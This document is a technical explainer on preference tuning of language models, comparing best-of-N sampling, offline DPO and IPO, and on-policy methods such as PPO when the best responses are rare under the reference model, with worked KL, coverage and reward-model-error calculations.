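# Best-of-N, offline DPO and on-policy reward optimisation when the best responses are rare under the reference model

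## What is being compared, and what is a low-density region?

Preference tuning is the stage of training that adjusts a language model towards responses people prefer. It follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and usually supervised fine-tuning on good answers. Developers collect judgements of which of two responses to a prompt is better, and use them to change the model. Some methods learn only from a fixed set of responses. Others have the model write new responses during training, score them, and learn from the scores. Writing new responses takes extra computation. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that it helped most where the starting model seldom produced the responses with the highest reward.

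### Responses as a probability distribution

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and the text so far. The probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to any prompt $x$. Researchers call this distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is the model before preference tuning.

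A low-density region is a set of responses to which the reference policy gives little total probability. The relevant quantity is the total probability of all good responses, because almost every long response is improbable on its own. If a model gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.9, the full string has a probability below one in a billion. Good responses can easily be rare even in total. If a good answer needs the right choice at ten separate points, and the model makes each choice correctly half the time, good answers have a total probability of 1 in 1,024.

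The preference data consist of triples: a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. In the standard recipe, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, the reference model writes both responses and a person picks the better one. Most of the theory then assumes a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$ behind people's choices, linked to them by the Bradley-Terry model:

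$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two responses have a reward gap of 0, people choose each one half the time. With a gap of 1 they choose the better response about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3 about 95%. Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps. The model also rules out circular preferences, in which people usually prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

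Nobody observes $r^*$, so developers estimate it with a reward model. They fit this network, usually another language model that outputs a single number, to the pairs by maximising the average of $\ln \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The estimate can be badly wrong about kinds of response that the pairs do not contain.

### The objective and its solution

Given a reward, the usual aim is to raise it without moving too far from the reference policy:

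$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the tuned policy lies from the reference, and each nat lowers the objective by the constant $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it was fitted to, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) still takes this KL-penalised objective as the objective of reinforcement-learning fine-tuning for language models.

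It has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is $\pi^*$ itself.

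The optimum $\pi^*$ reweights the reference policy, so the odds between any two responses are their odds under the reference multiplied by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$. Tuning of this kind can't produce a response that has zero probability under the reference, and a response with a very small probability needs a very large exponential factor to become likely.

### One response in a thousand

Suppose that, for some prompt, the excellent responses have a total probability of 0.001 under the reference policy. Each excellent response has reward 1 and every other response has reward 0.

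Moving all the probability onto the excellent set, while keeping the proportions inside it, multiplies every probability there by 1,000. The KL divergence from the reference model is then $\ln 1000$, about 6.9 nats, which is the minimum for any policy that always answers excellently. The objective is $1 - 6.9\beta$ for this policy and 0.001 for the reference model. At $\beta = 0.2$, the always-excellent policy scores about −0.38, which is worse than no tuning.

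The optimum usually lies between these extremes, with a share of excellent responses equal to $0.001\,e^{1/\beta} / (0.001\,e^{1/\beta} + 0.999)$:

| β | Share of excellent responses under π* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.145 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 96% |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% |

Halving $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.1 shifts the optimal policy abruptly from mostly ordinary responses to almost all excellent ones. The two kinds are equally likely when $e^{1/\beta} = 999$, at $\beta \approx 0.145$.

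Tajwar and colleagues remark, in discussing purely offline methods, that a policy must move further from the reference when the reward fits the reference poorly. This applies to on-policy methods too. The 6.9 nats calculated above are a property of the target, so an on-policy algorithm has to cover the same distance as an offline one. A model that still gives excellent answers only 0.7% of the time after tuning at $\beta = 0.5$ may already be at the optimum of its objective. In that case a better optimiser would not help, because the penalty for making excellent answers more frequent would outweigh the extra reward.

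Whether a given $\beta$ is strong depends on the scale of the reward. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the example's gap of 1 is a fairly weak preference, with the better response preferred 73% of the time. Tajwar and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.5 for DPO, which fall on both sides of the switch in this example. If the gap were 3 instead of 1, the even split would come at $\beta \approx 0.43$.

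Greater rarity moves the switch surprisingly little. If the excellent set had probability one in a million, the even split would come at $\beta \approx 0.072$, half the earlier value, but the number of draws from the reference policy needed to see one excellent response would rise a thousandfold. A response can therefore be well worth reaching under the objective and still be very hard to find, and most of the differences between methods lie in how they handle this difficulty.

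### Two directions of KL, and the coverage coefficient

KL divergence is not symmetric. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, call $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ the reverse KL and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ the forward KL. Reverse KL averages over the tuned policy's own responses, so estimating it directly requires samples from the policy as it changes. Forward KL averages over the reference policy's responses, so a fixed dataset drawn from the reference is enough to estimate it.

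Reverse KL penalises the tuned policy for putting probability where the reference has little, while forward KL penalises it for giving little probability to responses that the reference favours. In the example, the policy that answers excellently half the time has a reverse KL from the reference of about 2.8 nats and a forward KL of about 0.7. For the policy that always answers excellently, reverse KL is 6.9 nats and forward KL is infinite, because that policy gives zero probability to responses that the reference still produces.

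Researchers also use "forward" and "reverse" when the comparison is with the target $\pi^*$ instead of the reference. Maximising the regularised objective is the same as minimising the reverse KL to $\pi^*$, as the derivation showed. Supervised training on selected or weighted responses from the reference minimises a forward KL to the distribution defined by the selection or weighting.

Another way to express distance is the coverage coefficient, which Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, define for a target policy $\pi$ as

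$$C^{\pi}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Coverage can be measured by the average factor by which the target raises the probability of its own responses, with a large value meaning poor coverage. For the always-excellent policy it is 1,000. If the target always gave one particular excellent response with reference probability one in a million, it would be 1,000,000, so requiring one exact answer is much harder than requiring any good one. Some theoretical work, such as *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026), uses the largest ratio instead of the average. For the half-excellent policy the average is about 250 and the largest ratio is 500. The difference can be much greater when a target puts a tiny probability on a response the reference almost never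 produces.

### What each method does in one step

Best-of-N sampling draws $N$ responses to each prompt from the reference policy, scores them with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. It does this at inference time, without training any model.

Best-of-N training starts the same way, then treats the best response as a correct answer and takes a gradient step to raise $\ln \pi(y_{\text{best}} \mid x)$. In the offline form, the $N$ responses are sampled once from the reference policy and stay fixed. In the on-policy form, the current policy periodically generates a new batch. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) keeps all the responses and multiplies each one's log-likelihood by $e^{r/\beta}$. With unlimited samples from the reference policy and an exact reward, it would learn exactly $\pi^*$. In practice the number of samples is finite, and a response that was never sampled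 receives no weight, however good it is.

Supervised training on preferred responses, which Tajwar and colleagues call Pref-FT, raises the likelihood of $y_w$ in each pair and ignores $y_l$.

DPO, direct preference optimisation, uses both halves of the pair. Rafailov and colleagues took the solution for $\pi^*$ and rearranged it to give the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

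The awkward term $\beta \ln Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry model. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy being trained and the reference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

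In DPO, the implicit reward $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ takes the place of a reward model. Each step pushes $\ln \pi(y_w \mid x)$ up and $\ln \pi(y_l \mid x)$ down, with a large weight when the implicit reward ranks the pair the wrong way. On the first step the policy equals the reference, so every implicit reward is zero and all pairs have equal weight.

IPO, identity preference optimisation, is a close relative that Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023. Its starting point, as *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) recounts, is a worry that DPO can drift towards policies that always give one answer. IPO maximises the probability that the policy's response beats one from a fixed comparison policy, less a KL penalty with weight $\tau$, and the loss that results is a squared error:

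$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)} - \ln \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

The log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one should end up exactly $1/(2\tau)$ above their reference value for every pair. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that a rare preferred response can therefore remain less likely than the rejected one even when the loss is zero. If the reference makes $y_w$ a thousand times less likely than $y_l$, $y_w$ starts 6.9 nats behind, and a margin smaller than that leaves $y_l$ more likely. Tajwar and colleagues used $\tau = 0.05$ in their toy problems, which gives a margin of 10 nats and would make $y_w$ about 22 times as likely as $y_l$.

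REINFORCE and PPO (proximal policy optimisation) are reinforcement-learning algorithms. In a REINFORCE step, the current policy generates a batch of responses and the reward model scores them. The algorithm subtracts the batch average from each score and divides by the spread of the scores. It then moves $\ln \pi(y \mid x)$ for each response in proportion to the result, so responses that scored above average become more likely and those that scored below average become less likely. REINFORCE uses each batch only once. PPO may take several steps on the same batch, and it limits the influence of responses whose probability has changed too much since the policy generated them. A common implementation of the KL penalty subtracts $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ from each response's score.

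On-policy DPO combines the two ideas. The current policy generates several responses to a prompt, and the reward model ranks them. A higher-ranked and a lower-ranked response become $y_w$ and $y_l$, and the policy is trained on this pair with the DPO loss.

Tajwar and colleagues classify training methods by whether they use on-policy sampling, sample reuse and a negative gradient. On-policy sampling means that the training responses come from the current policy. Sample reuse, which applies only to on-policy methods, means taking more than one gradient step on the same response, as PPO may and REINFORCE does not. A negative gradient is an explicit term in the update that lowers the probability of particular responses. Supervised training also lowers the probability of some responses when it raises that of others, since probabilities sum to one, but it does not control which ones. The table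 follows their grouping by on-policy sampling and negative gradient, leaves out sample reuse, and adds best-of-N sampling and on-policy DPO.

| Method | Where the responses come from | On-policy sampling | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N sampling | reference policy, at time of use | no training | no training |
| Best-of-N training, RWR (offline) | fixed dataset | no | no |
| Pref-FT | preferred halves of fixed pairs | no | no |
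| DPO, IPO | fixed pairs | no | yes |
| Best-of-N training, RWR (on-policy) | current policy, redrawn in batches | yes | no |
| REINFORCE, PPO | current policy | yes | yes |
| On-policy DPO or IPO | current policy, paired by score | yes | yes |

Methods marked "yes" under on-policy sampling are on-policy to different degrees. If a method draws one huge batch and takes hundreds of steps on it, most of those steps use responses from an outdated version of the policy.

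DPO, PPO and RWR share $\pi^*$ as their ideal end point, given a correct reward and the same $\beta$. Offline best-of-N training targets the distribution of the best of $N$ draws; with $N = 10$ in the example above, about 1% of that distribution is excellent. IPO optimises the probability of winning a comparison rather than the Bradley-Terry reward. Tajwar and colleagues' claim that all such methods seek the same optimal policy in theory, and differ in practice because data and computation are finite, is therefore slightly too broad.

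### New samples are not new labels

On-policy methods usually receive no new human feedback during training. In the standard PPO recipe, people label one batch of response pairs, developers fit a reward model to those pairs, and the reward model then scores everything the policy generates. Tajwar and colleagues class these methods as a form of offline reinforcement learning because, although the responses are new, every judgement about them derives from the original dataset. If on-policy training beats offline DPO in such a comparison, it does so without any additional information about what people want, which makes the result harder to explain.

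Fresh labels are new preference judgements, made by people or a stronger model, on newly written responses, and they do add information. A method can also use new samples without scoring them. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes one that learns preferences from fixed pairs and uses the policy's unlabelled responses only to estimate and limit the reverse KL. The word "online" does not distinguish these cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), an overview that calls online versus offline data perhaps the most consequential design choice, treats "online" and "on-policy" as synonyms.

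### Two conditions, and how each can fail alone

The excellent responses in the example are rare under the reference policy, which is one possible obstacle. There can be another in the preference data, and Tajwar and colleagues give the two separate names.

Reward-reference alignment, their condition C1, is the extent to which the highest-reward responses are also likely under the reference policy. They suggest measuring it with any divergence between $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $\exp(r^*)$, and liken it to the ratios that define coverage coefficients. Preference-data coverage, their condition C2, is broadly how well the responses in the preference pairs represent the ones that matter. They measure it more narrowly, as the average probability that the reference policy gives to the responses in the dataset.

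The two can differ because the preference pairs need not come from the reference policy. Song and colleagues use a separate symbol, $\mu$, for the policy that generated the data, and public datasets often contain the output of several other models. When the model that generated a dataset is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune their starting model on the preferred responses, so that the reference more closely resembles the data.

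Only alignment fails if, for example, people want the shortest possible answers, the reference model writes at length, and each pair consists of two samples from the reference. The data resemble the model's own output, so coverage in the narrow sense is high. The comparisons also correctly favour brevity, since the shorter response wins each time. But the best answers lie far in the tail of the reference model's distribution.

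In the opposite case, suppose people want answers of about the length the reference already favours, but the pairs come from another model that writes only one-line replies. The policy hardly needs to move. However, the longer reply wins in every pair, so a reward model fitted to them may well score longer answers higher without limit and push the policy past the length people want. Tajwar and colleagues did not test this combination, so their advice that offline methods suffice when the reward and the reference agree is based on settings where the data were also adequate.

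Their narrow measure of coverage does not show how many good responses the data contain. Pairs drawn from the reference policy get close to the best possible score, yet in the one-in-a-thousand example only about 20 of 10,000 such pairs would include an excellent response. The setting they label as low in coverage used artificially shortened responses, which the reference policy seldom writes but the reward favoured. Results from that setting therefore concern data unlike the model's own output, and are weak evidence about data with no good responses.

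## How many samples does best-of-N need?

Best-of-N sampling can return an excellent response only if at least one of its draws is excellent. Let $p$ be the total probability of the excellent responses to a prompt under the reference policy. A single draw misses them with probability $1-p$, and $N$ independent draws all miss with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

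$$P(\text{hit}) = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

For small $p$ this is close to $1-e^{-Np}$, so drawing $1/p$ responses produces a hit only about 63% of the time. A 95% chance of a hit requires $N = \ln 0.05/\ln(1-p)$ draws, or roughly $3/p$, and a 99% chance requires roughly $4.6/p$.

| $p$ | Chance of a hit, N = 10 | Chance of a hit, N = 1,000 | N for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65% | almost 100% | 29 |
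| 0.01 | 10% | over 99.99% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 1% | 63% | 2,995 |
| 0.000001 | 0.001% | 0.1% | about 3 million |

If a developer uses the same $N$ for every prompt, it can be larger than necessary for some prompts and too small to help on others. For example, 1,000 samples are far more than enough when $p = 0.1$, but when $p$ is one in a million, there is only about a 0.1% chance that they include any of the best responses.

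The formula also assumes that the reward model scores excellent responses higher than all others. The next two subsections keep this assumption.

### Why the cost is exponential in the distance

The outputs of best-of-N follow a distribution of their own, and the KL divergence of this distribution from the reference policy has a simple formula. Rank the responses to a prompt by reward, and let $u$ be the fraction of the reference policy's output that a response beats. If there are no ties and each response has a negligible probability, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single draw. The best of $N$ draws ranks below $u$ only when all $N$ draws do, which happens with probability $u^N$, so its density is $Nu^{N-1}$. Best-of-N thus multiplies the probability of a response at rank $u$ by $Nu^{N-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor:

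$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\ln\left(Nu^{N-1}\right)du = \ln N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln u] = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The last step uses the fact that $\ln u$ averages $-1/N$ for the best of $N$ draws.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this expression is only an upper bound, although researchers had often treated it as exact for any model. Their counterexample is a model with two possible answers, each with probability one half. Best-of-N can at most give the better answer every time, so its KL divergence from the reference never exceeds $\ln 2$ (about 0.69 nats), whereas the formula grows without limit as $N$ increases.

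The formula is accurate when the $N$ draws almost never contain a duplicate. If no response has probability above $\delta$, the formula overstates the divergence by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. For long free text, with $\delta$ around one in a billion, this bound is about 0.002 nats at $N = 1{,}000$. Ties in reward also make the true divergence smaller than the formula's value. In the running example, which has only two reward levels, the divergence at 2,995 draws is 6.4 nats, while the formula gives 7.0.

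A cruder limit, often easier to use, is that best-of-N can't raise the probability of any response more than $N$-fold, because it can output a response only if one of its draws produced it. If a set of responses has probability 0.001 under the reference model, always answering from that set means a thousandfold increase, so it takes at least 1,000 draws even to come near that policy. The KL divergence of best-of-N from the reference model is at most 1.4 nats with 10 draws, 5.9 with a thousand and 12.8 with a million. Each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many draws.

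*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian et al., 2024) connects this growth to response length. It compares best-of-N with the policy that has the highest expected reward among those whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most $\Delta$ nats. For long responses, the two nearly coincide when $N = e^{\Delta}$. The proof makes the strong simplifying assumptions that tokens are drawn independently from the same distribution and that the reward is a sum of per-token rewards. A divergence of $\delta$ nats per token then adds up to $m\delta$ nats over $m$ tokens, so $N = e^{m\delta}$. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token response needs about 22,000 samples and a 400-token response about 485 million.

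In real language models, each token depends on earlier ones, so these figures are only a rough guide. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) examines whether the equivalence holds when the tokens form a Markov chain, in which each token depends on a limited stretch of recent text.

The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of choices a good answer requires, because best-of-N scores only complete responses. If a good answer requires ten independent choices and the model gets each one right half the time, best-of-N needs about 3,070 full responses for a 95% chance of at least one good answer. If a scorer could judge each choice immediately, eight tries at each choice would produce a good answer 96% of the time, while generating only as much text as eight full responses.

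Blockwise best-of-N, which selects the best continuation one segment at a time, exploits this. Beirami and colleagues, citing earlier work by Mudgal and colleagues, say that it generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and KL with a tenth of the samples. But it needs a scorer that can judge unfinished text, which is hard when the quality of an answer only becomes clear at the end.

### High win rates, short distances

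These sample requirements seem hard to reconcile with the finding of Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, that best-of-N has close to the highest win rate possible for a given KL divergence from the reference policy. The win rate is how often a response from the tuned policy beats a fresh response from the reference policy. Without ties, best-of-N has a win rate of $N/(N+1)$, because the fresh response and the $N$ candidates are all draws from the same distribution, so the fresh one is the best of them with probability $1/(N+1)$. Ten draws give a win rate of 91%, and a hundred give 99%.

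Gui and colleagues then derive the policy with the highest possible win rate at each KL divergence. It multiplies the reference probability of a response by a factor proportional to $e^{cu}$, where $u$ is again the response's rank and the constant $c$ depends on the allowed divergence. Best-of-N uses $u^{N-1}$ instead, and its win rate is only slightly lower. The gap in win rate is largest at $N = 2$, where their formulas give 66.7% for best-of-N and 67.6% for the optimal policy at the same divergence of 0.19 nats.

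There is no contradiction, because a method can win about as often as possible at a given distance from the reference policy and still be unable to move far from it. Suppose the excellent responses are the top 0.1% of a continuous ranking. Best-of-10 lies 1.4 nats from the reference policy, and almost no policy at that distance wins more often. It returns an excellent response only 1% of the time, but it still wins often because a response in the top tenth is usually good enough. Raising $N$ to 3,000 increases the share of excellent responses to 95% but the win rate only from 91% to 99.97%, so someone tracking the win rate would see little reason to draw more than a hundred samples.

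So the near-optimality depends on scoring a response by its rank. Gui and colleagues justify this by noting that preference judgements give an order but not a numerical scale. (The Bradley-Terry model does recover reward gaps, but only by assuming a particular relationship between gaps and choices.) They also accept that win rate is the wrong measure when rewards have an absolute scale, because a narrow win and a wide one then have different values. For example, if one attempt at a mathematical proof in a thousand is correct, a nearly correct attempt may beat almost all the others and still be useless.

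Yang and colleagues' result concerns expected reward, so best-of-N's efficiency isn't purely due to measuring win rate. They also prove that any policy within the KL budget whose expected reward is close to the optimum must be close to the optimal policy. However, their equivalence assumes that best-of-N takes $e^{\Delta}$ draws to match a policy $\Delta$ nats from the reference model.

Best-of-N needs this many samples for every answer. Training a model to imitate best-of-N moves the sampling to an earlier stage, but someone must still draw enough samples to get the rare responses into the training data.

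### When the reward model makes mistakes

If the scores were exact, more draws could never hurt. Huang and colleagues study what happens when they are not. The true reward $r^*$ lies between 0 and a maximum, which is 1 in what follows. The algorithm sees only an estimate $\hat r$, with mean squared error

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[(\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y))^2\right].$$

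The loss here is the regret, the expected true reward of a target policy minus that of the algorithm. The target's coverage coefficient, $C$, is 1,000 when the target is the always-excellent policy.

For any algorithm that works by drawing responses from the reference policy and scoring them, and any $C$ of at least 16, there are problems in which the regret is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, however many responses the algorithm draws. The reward model's error is averaged over the reference policy's output, so it can hide large mistakes about rare responses. If all the error falls on a set with probability $1/C$, the scores there can be wrong by $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, since squaring this and multiplying by $1/C$ gives $\varepsilon^2$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $C = 1{,}000$, a reward model that seems accurate to within 0.01 could be wrong by 0.32 about every excellent response.

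For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the regret. Without its constants and logarithms it reads

$$\text{regret} \lesssim \frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

The search term, $C/N$, reflects the risk that no draw is as good as the target's responses, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. The error term, $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$, reflects the risk of choosing a response because its score overstates its quality. This term grows with $N$ because best-of-N can make a response up to $N$ times as likely, so the coverage coefficient of best-of-N can be as large as $N$. The calculation in the previous paragraph then applies with $N$ in place of $C$.

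One kind of bad response is enough to cause this. Suppose one response in ten thousand is worthless and should score 0 but gets the highest score of all, 1, while every other score is exact. The mean squared error is 0.0001, so $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Best-of-100 returns the worthless response 1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 returns it 63% of the time. A developer who checked the reward model on a few hundred ordinary responses would probably miss the fault.

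With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the terms of the simplified bound behave as follows.

| N | Error term | Search term, C = 100 | Search term, C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 460 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 2.2 |
| 2,150 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The two terms are equal at $N = (C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$. For $C = 100$ this is about 460 draws, with each term at about 0.2. For $C = 1{,}000$ it is about 2,150 draws, with each term at about 0.46. Their sum is then 0.93, and the worst possible regret is 1, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. These numbers illustrate the shape of the bound and are not forecasts for a real model. They do show why rarity and reward error are worse together. Rare targets require many draws, and with more draws the selected response is more likely to be one that the reward model overrates.

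Huang and colleagues give two constructions that rule out much of the improvement the upper bound leaves possible for best-of-N. In the first, the regret of best-of-N grows roughly as $\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$ even though the target has good coverage. The second shows that, for every choice of $N$, some problem with good coverage leaves a regret of about $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ or more, ignoring logarithms. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ that is about 0.046, while the limit on all algorithms would allow something nearer 0.01. Both constructions are worst cases that place the reward model's errors where they do the most damage, and a real model's errors may do less. But a developer generally can't tell at what $N$ the damage begins, particularly as it can differ from prompt to prompt.

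Best-of-N has a better guarantee if the largest ratio between the target's probabilities and the reference policy's, $C_\infty$, is small. The search term then becomes $e^{-N/C_\infty}$, which falls much faster than $C/N$ as $N$ grows. Choosing $N$ near $C_\infty\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ brings the regret close to the general limit, with $C_\infty$ in place of $C$. This guarantee applies to the always-excellent policy in the running example, which makes every excellent response 1,000 times as likely, so its average and largest ratios are both 1,000. With a more accurate reward model, $\varepsilon = 0.001$, about 6,900 draws give a simplified bound of 0.08, compared with 0.2 from the weaker bound at its balance point of 10,000 draws.

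Many targets are less convenient. Huang and colleagues point out that when a policy is much more sharply peaked than the reference, the largest ratio of its probabilities to the reference's can be exponentially large even if the average ratio is small.

### Penalising poor coverage

Best-of-N has one setting, $N$, which controls both how widely it searches and how far it trusts the scores. Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two. It aims at the policy that maximises the estimated reward minus a penalty, as KL-regularised tuning does, but with the χ² divergence as the penalty. In their definition this divergence is $\tfrac12(C^{\pi}-1)$, where $C^{\pi}$ is the coverage coefficient of the policy $\pi$, so the penalty falls directly on the quantity that magnifies reward errors. The solution is

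$$\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot\max\left\{\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta},\,0\right\},$$

where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The multiplier rises in a straight line with the score. Under a KL penalty it rises exponentially, and that makes the policy much harder to sample from: Huang and colleagues put the number of draws for simulating the KL solution by rejection sampling at around $e^{1/\beta}$, against roughly $1/\beta$ for the χ² solution. At $\beta = 0.1$ this is 22,000 against 10.

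The algorithm approximates this policy at inference time. It draws $N$ responses, scores them, and finds the $\lambda$ at which the multipliers average 1. It then goes through a batch of draws from the reference policy and accepts each one with probability equal to its multiplier divided by the largest multiplier a response could have. It returns the first accepted response, or one extra unfiltered draw if it accepts none. The experiments used the same batch for both steps.

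The rule limits how often a worthless response that gets a score of 1 is returned. At $\beta = 0.01$ no multiplier can exceed about 101, so if the response has probability one in ten thousand, the rule returns it at most about 1% of the time, even with unlimited draws. Best-of-N would return it more and more often as N grows.

However, the same cap applies to good responses. The algorithm protects against mistaken scores but doesn't make rare responses easier to find. In the running example with exact scores, $\beta = 0.01$ gives excellent responses a multiplier of about 101 and everything else a multiplier of 0.9. The policy then gives an excellent response about 10% of the time and needs around 100 draws per answer, much like best-of-N with the same budget. Setting $\beta = 0.001$ makes every answer excellent, but only one draw in a thousand passes.

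Huang and colleagues prove that with $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$ and enough draws, the regret is of order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which is the best any algorithm can guarantee, up to a constant factor. In the simplified arithmetic, $C = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ give a regret of about 0.1 for 1,000 draws. The best-of-N bound had two terms of 0.2 each at 460 draws. For $C = 1{,}000$, the regret is about 0.32 for about 3,200 draws. The guarantee doesn't weaken as $N$ grows, but in practice performance can still get worse if it starts out better than the guarantee. The ideal $\beta$ also depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, which nobody knows exactly.

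InferenceTimePessimism was tested on school-level mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, among other tasks, using language models of up to 7 billion parameters. For each prompt, 20,000 responses were generated and then resampled. With the smallest reward model, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as $N$ increased, even though the estimated reward was still rising. The accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism kept rising. The table shows the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy relative to the reference model, Phi-3-Mini, with an uncertainty of about one point on each figure.

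| Reward model | Best-of-N, N = 8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

InferenceTimePessimism clearly does better than best-of-N with the weakest reward model, but the two methods perform about equally with the two largest. The comparison favours InferenceTimePessimism a little, because the authors chose its best $\beta$ and held best-of-N at a single very large $N$. They suggest that the differences are small because an answer to these problems is either right or wrong, and the best policy spreads its probability evenly over the right ones. Its average and largest ratios are then equal, which is the case where their theory predicts that best-of-N does well. They expect a clearer separation on finer measures, such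 as whether the whole proof is correct, but did not test one. Correct answers to elementary problems are also unlikely to be very rare under these models, so the experiment tests the error term more than the search term.

### What changes when win rate is the measure

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) revisit the theory with a different measure of success. They argue that expected reward is artificial when people only supply comparisons. They also object to mean squared error, because multiplying all the scores by ten changes the error but leaves best-of-N's choices unchanged.

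They therefore define regret as a loss of win rate against the reference policy. The reward model's error becomes $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$, the chance that estimated and true rewards disagree about which of two reference responses is better, with half weight where only one of them sees a tie. For the distance between target and reference they use

$$\mathcal{E}_M = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\max\left\{\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-M,\,0\right\}\right],$$

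which is the part of the target's probability that stays out of reach if no response may gain more than $M$-fold. For the always-excellent policy it is 0.5 at $M = 500$ and 0 from $M = 1{,}000$ onwards.

Again without constants and logarithms, their bound on the win-rate regret of best-of-N is $N\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}} + \mathcal{E}_N$. As before, the error term grows with $N$ and the search term shrinks, but this bound has a matching lower bound. In the worst case, no algorithm that works with draws from the reference policy can improve on the win-rate regret of well-tuned best-of-N by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Best-of-N is therefore essentially optimal for win rate, whereas Huang and colleagues had found it suboptimal in their setting.

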